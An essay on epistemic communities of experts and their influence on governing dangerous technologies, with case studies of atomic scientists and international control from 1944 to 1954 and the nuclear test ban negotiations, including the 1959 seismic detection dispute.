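# What made past expert communities influential in governing dangerous technologies

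## What an epistemic community is and how its influence can be tested

Since 1945, several groups of scientists and other specialists have tried to shape how governments handle dangerous technologies. Physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. Chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Climate scientists have warned about greenhouse gases for decades. The most recent group is the AI safety community, made up of the researchers, institutes, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

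Their results differ widely. The physicists did not get international control. The chemists got a treaty that phased out most of the gases they had warned about. Governments have signed climate treaties, but world emissions kept rising for decades afterwards. Governments may have followed some groups and not others partly because of who the experts were, whom they could reach and how well they agreed. They may also have acted for reasons of their own, and might have done much the same without any advice.

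Political scientists call such groups epistemic communities, from the Greek word for knowledge. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) traces the term to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who used it in 1968, and to Ernst Haas, who brought it into the study of international relations. His son Peter Haas developed the version most scholars still use. In 1992 he edited a special issue of the journal *International Organization* with case studies of expert groups, including Emanuel Adler's on nuclear arms control and his own on the ozone layer.

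### Haas's definition

Haas (1992), in that issue's opening article, *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an "authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things, which an imaginary group of ecologists studying a polluted sea can illustrate.

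- Values, which give the members a reason to act. The ecologists might hold that no country may foul the sea for the others on its shores.
- Causal beliefs, which link practices to problems and policies to outcomes. They might agree that sewage and farm runoff do more damage than oil tankers, so that limits on runoff would help most.
- Tests of validity, meaning the group's own criteria for weighing knowledge. They would agree on which water samples and models count as good evidence, and so on how to settle a dispute among themselves.
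- A policy aim. They would all press for the same kind of measure, for example a treaty that limits discharges from land.

Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists, meet formally or live in different countries. Haas notes that the communities are fairly small in practice.

Haas expects an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermine its causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on because its case rests on what its members want. This test is hard to apply because such findings may never appear. A social movement has shared values and often a clear demand, but no agreed body of knowledge. Cross gives the example of "Free Tibet" activists, who act from moral conviction and may turn to human rights lawyers for expertise. A profession has shared knowledge but no common policy aim. Economists as a whole are a profession, while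 the followers of John Maynard Keynes, who shared a view of how economies work and what governments should do, could form an epistemic community.

### Uncertainty, interpretation, institutionalisation

Haas describes three steps by which such a group gains influence. The first is uncertainty, when officials face a problem they do not understand and need someone to explain the physical or social process behind it and how each possible action would affect that process. Spies and diplomats can report on other governments' intentions, but they cannot supply this explanation. A crisis often exposes officials' lack of understanding. After a shock, leaders may not know which allies or strategies would keep them in power, and their usual procedures may break down, so they look for advice in new places. Sometimes the experts' own findings cause the shock when they reach the news.

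The experts then interpret the problem, telling officials what kind of problem they face, which can change what a government takes its own interest to be. They may name that interest directly or describe the problem in a way that lets officials work it out. They also narrow the choice of policies by explaining why some options would fail.

An epistemic community's influence lasts when it is institutionalised. Its members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international bodies, where their view of the problem becomes part of routine work. Officials they have persuaded in one state then influence officials in others. Haas argues that cooperation that starts this way can continue after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted.

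He also sets limits to the theory. How far states act on experts' preferences remains "strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally", and he reports that earlier studies of American regulation found that scientists had only slight and passing effects on policy. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. Expert influence also does not always lead to cooperation. On international commodity agreements, specialists reached a new consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and attempts at coordination collapsed.

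### Conditions for influence

Later researchers tried to establish when experts persuade. Cross collects their findings in a table that condenses an earlier summary by the political scientist Anthony Zito. Six conditions in it bear most directly on dangerous technologies:

- Officials are uncertain, because the issue is new or complex or because past policies have disappointed them.
- The experts can reach all the top decision makers whose consent they need.
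- They enter early and shape the terms of the debate, which works better than trying to sway the final decision.
- Competing networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims.
- Respected quantitative data exist, in place of subjective judgements.
- The experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.

Experts control only some of these conditions. They can seek access and get involved early, but they cannot make an issue measurable or choose the institutions that receive their advice. If the list is right, governments followed one group and ignored another partly because the groups faced different problems.

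The evidence behind the list is fairly narrow. Most of the studies examine a single case, and many concern the European Union. Zito, a sceptic, chose European acid rain policy as an easy test because the EU gives experts many ways into policymaking. He still found that an idea could fail at many points, and that experts did best in the early stages, before anyone knew the costs of change. Conditions that help experts in an easy case may not be enough where national security is at stake.

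Cross adds her own hypothesis to these conditions, that the more internally cohesive a community is, the more it will influence policy. She proposes measuring cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, which professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. Each measure runs from weak to strong, and a community need not score highly on all four. Her examples come from Brussels. She reports that when firm instructions from their capitals would break an existing consensus, senior military officers from EU member states often skip the meeting and send their deputies to read the instructions out.

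The hypothesis is plausible, but these examples do not isolate the effect of cohesion. The officers also have excellent access because they already sit on official committees, and either factor could explain their success. A better test would examine a cohesive group outside government or a divided one inside it.

Cross also disagrees with Haas about crises. She argues that uncertainty is the normal state of international politics, so experts can be active at all times and bring about change gradually. A crisis may lead officials to seek advice without following it, and the experts they consult are likely to have established themselves beforehand. In her example of cholera, scientists agreed on the cause only in the late 1890s, and that agreement allowed governments to adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

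### Criticisms and replies

In 1999, David Toke argued that Haas gave experts too much credit and treated environmental groups as merely amplifying what scientists had already said. Claire Dunlop's 2000 reply, *Epistemic Communities*, partly defends Haas. She reads him as claiming only that experts hold an agreed view, which later findings may overturn, not that they possess the truth. But she accepts that his framework cannot explain how experts deal with other groups. She quotes Karen Litfin, who studied the ozone negotiations and objected that the approach neglects how scientific information "simply rationalises or reinforces existing political conflicts".

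Ronald Krebs argued that experts may guide governments on technical questions such as the effects of pollution, but that state leaders rarely learn about the basic issues of international politics from them. He also suspected that members of epistemic communities might be serving their own careers or their countries' strategic interests. Cross replies that many experts already have access because they work inside government, and that diplomats and generals can themselves form epistemic communities. But the more officials count as experts, the harder it becomes to tell expert influence from a government's own will, so a claim of influence is easier to test when advisers are separate from the officials they advise.

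The charge about national interest has some empirical support. Dunlop's handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities* (2011) describes a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union whose policy preferences varied with their left-right values and national context. Haas had granted that social background colours technical advice, but he denied that it colours all advice in the same way or that the distortion must last.

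In *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation*, the negotiation scholar James Sebenius (1992) describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" that tries to grow into a winning coalition, one large enough to get its policy adopted. On this view, knowledge has little influence without bargaining, and Sebenius objects that Haas's approach has almost no theory of bargaining. He still credits the approach with helping to explain where the parties' interests come from and with emphasizing perception and learning. If he is right, experts who succeed will usually have had allies, and a study that looks only at the experts will overstate their influence. Whaling may be an example. Whale biologists lost political ground in the 1970s, and Dunlop suggests that some may have deliberately allied with environmentalists because the environmentalists were gaining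 influence.

Dunlop herself criticizes Haas for not ranking his four criteria. Without a ranking, the definition does not establish whether members would give up their preferred policy or soften a causal claim to keep an ally, and this determines what sort of coalition they can join. Cross proposes professionalism as the central feature, which helps to explain why a group holds together but not what it would give up.

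This vagueness has affected how researchers use the term. Dunlop counted 638 works across 54 disciplines that cite Haas's 1992 article and found that few identify a community by its four shared beliefs. Most use "epistemic community" for any group of experts who give advice. The term's popularity is therefore weak evidence that expert influence is common.

### How to test a claim of influence

Haas calls his method "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher first identifies the community's members, often from names that recur on delegation lists and background reports. Early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews are then used to establish what the members believed. Early documents matter most, because people adjust their recollections once a policy has succeeded. The researcher then traces the members' activities, shows where they affected decision makers,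 and asks which other credible outcomes their influence ruled out.

Comparing policy before the experts became active with policy during and after their activity strengthens the case that they had influence, as does comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Both comparisons can mislead. A crisis that brings experts into government may also change policy directly, so a before-and-after comparison can attribute the crisis's effect to the experts' advice. Experts may also be most active in countries already inclined to listen to them.

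Governments sometimes pick expert communities to justify a decision they have already made, and Dunlop distinguishes these from communities that arise on their own. In her research on growth hormones in farming, expert groups in the European Union and the United States read the same evidence differently, and governments used them to defend opposite policies. A researcher who found expert arguments in the official papers on each side could wrongly conclude that experts had made both policies. A test of influence therefore has to establish when officials formed their view and when they heard the advice.

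A claim that experts influenced an outcome also has to explain that outcome better than accounts that leave the experts out. The most common of these cite state interest, industry interest or public protest, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | When policy should change | Where it should change first | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert influence | After advice reaches officials, even if power and profits stay the same | Where experts hold posts or have close contacts | Officials take over the experts' reasoning and specific proposals |
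| State interest | When threats or the balance of power shift | In states that gain security or wealth from the change | Officials argue from national advantage and cite experts selectively |
| Industry interest | When leading firms stand to gain, or to lose little | In the home countries of those firms | Firms change position before the government does |
| Public protest | When protest peaks or elections approach | Where the movement is largest | Officials worry about voters and answer the protesters' demands |

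These explanations can overlap, and state interest is the hardest to separate. Haas argues that experts help define a state's interests, so proof that a government acted in its own interest does not refute him. Researchers can instead ask whether the government already saw its interest that way before it heard the experts. Counterfactual reasoning can help them judge this by considering what the same officials, under the same pressures, would probably have done without the advice.

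Dunlop argues that an international agreement is too high a standard for success, because Haas's cases show the most that experts can achieve. She would instead ask what decision makers learned. That is sensible, but a government can understand a risk well and still do nothing about it, so a test of influence over dangerous technologies needs to record both whether officials changed their minds and whether policy changed afterwards.

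### Four dimensions for comparing cases

Four dimensions make it possible to compare expert communities that worked on different technologies in different decades.

Membership covers who belongs to an expert community, by discipline, country and employer, and how far they agree. It includes Cross's idea of cohesion and whether the community has rivals. In South Africa, for example, Jeremy Youde found one expert community on AIDS and a "counter-epistemic community" that offered a fundamentally different account of the disease and radically different policies.

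Institutional access covers the posts, committees and formal procedures through which experts reach decision-makers. The kind of access also matters, since an adviser whom a president can dismiss is in a weaker position than a panel that a treaty requires governments to consult.

Partisan positioning is how closely people identify an expert community with one political party, whether because of the community's own acts or because its opponents have tied it to that party. Neither Haas's definition nor the conditions listed above include it, but Sebenius's argument gives a reason to add it. Experts who need allies to win may find them mainly in one party, and the alliance that gets a policy adopted can leave the policy vulnerable when the other party takes office.

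Durability of influence is how long experts' effect on policy outlasts the officials, crisis or mood that first made it possible. Adler and Haas (1992) argue in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* that influence persists mainly through the institutions experts help create. The experts' own standing can fade sooner. In another study from the 1992 issue, specialists persuaded governments to include services such as banking in world trade talks, and Cross reports that their influence waned once governments had accepted the idea. Measuring durability therefore requires tracking both how long officials keep consulting the experts and how long the rules the experts inspired stay in force.

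## The atomic scientists and the failure of international control, 1944–1954

Some of the first people to call for international control of nuclear weapons were physicists building them. During the Second World War the United States, with British help, ran the Manhattan Project, a secret programme to make an atomic bomb. Several of its scientists came to believe that other countries would soon have the bomb too, that no military defence would work against it, and that only an agreement among governments could prevent an arms race. In Haas's terms, they had shared causal beliefs and a policy aim before the weapon existed. Much of what follows draws on *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a history of the years 1944 to 1951 that concentrates on the American side because historians have written far less about Soviet decisions.

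### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Allied bomb project when he reached England. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He therefore wanted Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was finished and to begin talks on controlling it together. He thought control would work only in an "open world", where no country could hide work that might threaten the others.

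Bohr had no official post from which to argue for this, but he had influential friends. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge, took his ideas to Roosevelt, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for British uranium work, raised the subject with Churchill. When Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, the prime minister bickered with his scientific adviser and Bohr hardly got to speak. In August he had a long talk with Roosevelt and left encouraged. A few weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and rejected the proposal. In their note of the conversation, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

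J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, later blamed a misunderstanding. In lectures that The New York Review of Books published in abridged form, he pointed out that the leaders had refused to inform "the world", whereas Bohr had proposed a private approach to Stalin. Suspicion of Bohr also played a part, since a Soviet physicist had written to invite him to Russia and Churchill thought him close to "mortal crimes". Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, was less worried. He wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944, Atomic Archive) that he had discussed Bohr with General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and that neither saw much danger of indiscretion.

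Bohr never regained contact with the president. He had met two of Cross's conditions for influence by coming early and reaching the top decision makers, but his access consisted of two conversations that friends had arranged. A formal post gave only limited protection against being shut out. Two days later Bush complained, in a second memorandum that Atomic Archive reproduces, that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill over post-war atomic relations without consulting his American advisers.

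### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent their own advice to a committee set up by Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who in 1939 had urged the government to start a bomb programme. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) reasoned in *The Franck Report* that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and so large a country probably had uranium. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They thought a bigger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first.

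They then applied this reasoning to the war with Japan. They believed that only a lack of trust stood in the way of an international agreement, and that a surprise attack with the bomb would destroy trust. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If the government thought an agreement unlikely, they advised delaying even the demonstration, because rival countries would join the arms race more slowly if they were unsure whether the bomb worked.

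Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found this unpersuasive, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011). Szilard then appealed directly to Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. He and about 70 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

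The Chicago scientists' forecast of a Soviet bomb was good. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, whereas Groves had usually predicted it would take twenty. Truman had nonetheless accepted Groves's view in early 1946. Groves controlled the secret information, so officials and the public assumed he knew best, and secrecy rules made it hard for better-informed scientists to contradict him.

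### Civilian control at home

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and newspapers wanted to hear from them. Associations formed at the project's laboratories, and in late 1945 they joined in what became the Federation of American Scientists. Between October and December about thirty scientists went to Washington to lobby Congress and talk to reporters. They opposed the May–Johnson Bill, which had military backing and would have given the military substantial influence over atomic research. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. It became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories and bomb plants.

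This is a fairly strong case of expert influence. The military's bill came first and had the support of Bush, Oppenheimer and James Conant, another senior science adviser. Most ordinary project scientists opposed it, and Congress moved towards their position. These scientists had political allies, however, because liberals generally favoured civilian control. Republicans and conservatives preferred military oversight, so the campaign put the scientists on one side of a partisan dispute.

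Their victory was also incomplete. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies had stolen atomic information, and public support for a military role rose. Congress added a military committee to advise the new commission and wrote strict secrecy into the law, although the scientists had spent months explaining that there was no single "atomic secret" to guard. The civilian commission continued to build bombs, and the American stockpile grew from 13 at the end of 1947 to 50 a year later.

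Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the domestic fight over civilian control hurt the campaign for international control. Republicans who sided with the military on the Act were more likely to side with it against international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom they quote, found that in 1946 scientists put far more effort into civilian control than into examining American plans for an international agreement.

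### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. Three others were company executives. Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist, taught the others how atomic energy worked and then did most of the drafting. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

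The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve largely the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question individuals as well as check the instruments. Able scientists would not want such a job, and inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new methods.

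The consultants proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, take over the dangerous steps from nations. It would own uranium and thorium mines and be the only operator of plants that could produce bomb material. If anyone else opened a mine, that alone would be a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The consultants thought this was manageable because uranium was indispensable and rich deposits occurred in few places. The authority would also do research, which would attract good staff and keep it ahead of anyone trying to cheat. National governments and companies could still run power plants on fuel that the authority supplied.

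The plan also had to leave countries secure if it collapsed. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. The United States would release information and hand over its facilities in stages. The consultants left open when the country would stop making bombs.

One technical assumption was weak. Like the Franck committee, the consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it could run a reactor but not explode. They conceded that a country with enough skill could reverse the process, and other scientists soon criticised them for relying on denaturing. Bohr thought the report should have focused more on ending secrecy.

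The State Department had nonetheless published a plan, written largely by a physicist, that contained many of the scientists' ideas. This meets one of the tests of influence described earlier, that officials adopt the experts' specific proposals.

### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch as the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Truman also gave him power to shape the policy. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy. When he presented his version of the policy on 14 June, he said, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

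| Issue | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | Owned and run by the international authority | Left to private industry, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up at the end of a staged process, with no date | Given up at the end of a staged process | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking force |
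| Violations | A warning that lets other states act in time | Swift and certain punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Punished under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished on atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources as the first step. The United States would have learned what the Soviet Union had before giving up anything comparable, and could then have withdrawn without losing much. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

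Most of the public argument was about the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block its decisions. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the focus on the veto was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond with or without a vote. Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

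In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan because it could not work without Soviet consent.

### Whether the original plan could have passed

Some of the Soviet objections applied only to Baruch's additions, but the more serious ones applied equally to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs during most of the transition, which the report's consultants had also allowed. Soviet leaders feared that foreign inspectors would find their atomic sites and help an enemy attack them. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. Stalin had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given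 it up.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control overdetermined, meaning that several causes pointed to the same result. They think agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality between the two powers. Their argument is persuasive about the Soviet side, although it rests on thinner sources there. Congress might well have rejected the original plan too, and Truman had picked Baruch to reassure its members.

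The more hopeful reading is that the experts created a rare political opportunity. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and formally offered to give it up, on terms that limited national sovereignty far more than the UN Charter did. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars who look to this history for lessons about AI often describe it as a rare opportunity. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the scientists with helping to create it, along with fear of the bomb, the shock of the war and post-war enthusiasm for new international bodies. Bohr's supporters would add that the best moment had already passed. He warned in a March 1945 memorandum that if governments waited until the race was under way, an offer would look like an attempt at coercion, and Soviet leaders saw the American offer in roughly that way.

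Nobody can show that an approach to Stalin in 1944 would have worked, because nobody tried it. The evidence supports only a brief period when American policy was open to international control. Some officials had backed control for tactical reasons, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. In 1947 Oppenheimer himself asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. State interest explains the outcome better than expert influence does, though the scientists did shape the American offer. Inspection, which the consultants had thought inadequate on its own, became the central problem in later arms control, when negotiators tried to verify much narrower limits.

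### Loyalty investigations and the Oppenheimer hearing

As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the qualities that had made the scientists useful began to count against them. They had colleagues abroad, favoured openness and mostly held progressive views. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, the physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". That year the Justice Department considered using a law against private negotiation with foreign governments to prosecute Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin. In 1950 the FBI began investigating Albert Einstein and eventually collected more than 1,500 pages on him.

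From 1947 to 1952, Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the atomic bomb, but President Truman went ahead with it. In late 1953 a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secret information.

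A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Much of the evidence concerned his left-wing associations before the war, which the government had known about when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. The charges also included his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one. In both votes, the only scientist voted in his favor. His clearance was due to expire the day after the commission's decision, so the commission could have let it lapse without a judgement.

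Party does not explain the whole pattern. The hearing took place under a Republican president, but Bohr had lost his access under Roosevelt, and the cases against Condon, Szilard and Einstein began under Truman. All of these scientists depended on the trust of officials who could withdraw it without answering their arguments. Even a place on a statutory committee did not protect Oppenheimer. The civilian commission that the scientists had fought for in 1946 ended his influence and lasted another two decades.

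## The nuclear test ban, 1957–1996

Three years after the Oppenheimer hearing, physicists were again advising a president, on a narrower subject than the control of all atomic energy. Since 1946, the United States had wanted a working system of control before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union had wanted to ban the bomb first. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, diplomats from both sides suggested a ban on nuclear tests as a manageable first step. The main difficulty was detecting secret tests, which seemed like a problem scientists could solve. If instruments could detect them, neither government would have to rely on the other's word.

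### Scientists in the White House

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket powerful enough to carry weapons to Western Europe. Eleven days later President Eisenhower met a panel of science advisers that Truman had set up in 1951 but never consulted. Its chairman, the physicist Isidor Rabi, had known Eisenhower since Eisenhower was president of Columbia University. Rabi asked him to appoint a science adviser, and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added that the adviser would need a supporting committee. By 1 December Killian had the post and the President's Science Advisory Committee existed, with direct access to Eisenhower.

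Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, suggests that scientists may never have had a firmer influence on national policy, before or since. Rigden also wrote Rabi's biography, and his account is warm. But the sequence of a shock, an uncertain leader and experts ready to explain the problem closely fits Haas's theory. It also supports Cross's point that the experts leaders consult in a crisis have usually established themselves beforehand.

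Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had heard about testing mainly from people who wanted to continue it. They included Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and had engineered the Oppenheimer hearing, and the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller. Teller told the president that a halt would be "a crime against humanity". After Sputnik, Killian asked Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, to lead a panel on a test ban. It considered whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two arsenals compared, and how a ban would affect the American weapons laboratories.

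Bethe's panel reported in March 1958. Its members thought monitoring stations, on-site inspections and flights over Soviet territory could verify a ban, except on small explosions. They also expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve its advantage. The Science Advisory Committee, with one member dissenting, recommended an end to testing in principle.

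Eisenhower already wanted a test moratorium in May 1954, before the committee advised him, partly for propaganda. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified records, includes his remark to the National Security Council that month that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists gave him a technical answer to Strauss, the commission's chairman, and framed it in terms of national advantage. Their influence was therefore real but is hard to separate from state interest.

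Physicists were divided over a test ban. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes the group around Teller and Lawrence as a minority with political influence. Teller directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, which was developing small battlefield weapons and had several to test before any moratorium began. His group had allies in the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, while Bethe's group had the president's attention.

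### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Eisenhower insisted that scientists agree on a monitoring system before political talks began. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suspected a delaying tactic and objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he accepted in May 1958. His government had announced in March that it was halting its tests, which put pressure on Washington to respond. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, told reporters that the American scientists would treat detection as a purely technical matter. The administration nonetheless balanced its delegation politically by sending Lawrence, who opposed a ban, Robert Bacher, who moderately favoured one, and James Fisk of Bell Laboratories as a neutral chairman.

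In July and August, experts from four Western and four Eastern countries held 30 sessions in Geneva. They reviewed the traces an explosion leaves, including sound waves in air and water, radioactive debris, radio signals and seismic waves. Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because their seismic waves can look like those of a small earthquake. The experts had data from only one such test, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier explosion of September 1957, and had to extrapolate from it to every other size.

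They still agreed on a report, which concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five. It did not make clear who would staff the posts or how the controlling organisation would decide to send inspectors. The day after they agreed on the report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the three governments opened negotiations on 31 October. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had signed the Franck Report and now edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, hoped that scientists of all countries could find a common language on problems that diplomats put to them in scientific terms.

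### The 1959 dispute over earthquakes

In October 1958, just before the negotiations opened, the United States finished a series of tests that included five underground explosions that produced useful seismic signals. American seismologists concluded from them that detection was considerably harder than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, then sent specialists to a second technical meeting in November 1959. The verbatim records, which Barth used, show how the two delegations drew different conclusions from the same explosions.

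Each delegation fitted a formula to the measurements:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

M is the seismic magnitude, which measures the strength of the signal, and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. For a one-kiloton test the logarithm is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2.

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
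| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |
| 45 kilotons | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |

The delegations therefore disagreed mainly about small tests. Half a unit of magnitude matters there because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit down the scale. The Geneva experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans now put the number at 25,000. The Soviet delegation first said 7,400, then 3,000 in its final report.

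The formulas account for much of this disagreement. A difference of 0.55 in magnitude changes the number of earthquakes by a factor of about 3.5, and dividing 25,000 by 3.5 gives roughly 7,000, close to the first Soviet figure. The formulas do not explain the later drop to 3,000. On the American count, a monitoring network would have to distinguish one small test from 25,000 natural events a year. Each event on Soviet soil that it could not identify would be a reason to ask for an inspection.

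The formulas differed because the delegations disagreed about which measurements to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded two stations in southern California because their readings were much lower than the others. He also excluded every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where he thought magnitude readings were unreliable. His selection gave a mean magnitude of 5.1 for one 22-kiloton test, against an American mean of 4.8. The American seismologist Carl Romney replied that his side used all the data. The statistician John Tukey accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers.

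The Soviet delegation rejected the new data because the American seismograph did not match the specification agreed in 1958, and Fisk answered that no existing seismograph did. Seismologists also had three magnitude scales that did not quite agree, and each side accused the other of misusing them.

The Air Force office that supplied the American earthquake count had overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and Burr and Montford note that the Soviet side had rightly challenged the figure. Air Force scientists also had doubts, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. This does not justify Riznichenko's choice of data, but as in the 1940s, secrecy kept scientists from correcting an official estimate.

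### Hiding a test in a cavern

The Americans also presented a theory of how a country could cheat on a test ban. At Teller's suggestion, scientists at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, had calculated the effect of exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over a wider area and pushes on the rock more gently, so less energy goes into the waves. The theorists called this decoupling and thought it could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, could then look like a one-kiloton explosion.

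Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, at first refused to discuss the theory. A colleague of his then suggested that a large cavity might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov also questioned the motives of Albert Latter, the RAND physicist who was presenting the theory and had written a book with Teller against a test ban. That objection did not apply to Bethe, who wanted a ban and defended the theory alongside Latter.

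Bethe's conduct is relevant to Haas's distinction between an epistemic community and an interest group because he publicly accepted a finding that made his preferred policy harder to achieve. The finding was weaker in practice than it sounded, since a cheating government would also have had to dig the cavern in secret. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls the claims about a 300-fold reduction exaggerated.

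### Experts divided by nation

Every scientist at the 1959 meeting took his own country's side, although the Americans disagreed widely among themselves about a test ban. Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its delegation to look for disagreements. But both delegations had broad instructions. The American terms of reference began with updating the estimates of what a network could detect, while the Soviet agenda excluded reopening those estimates.

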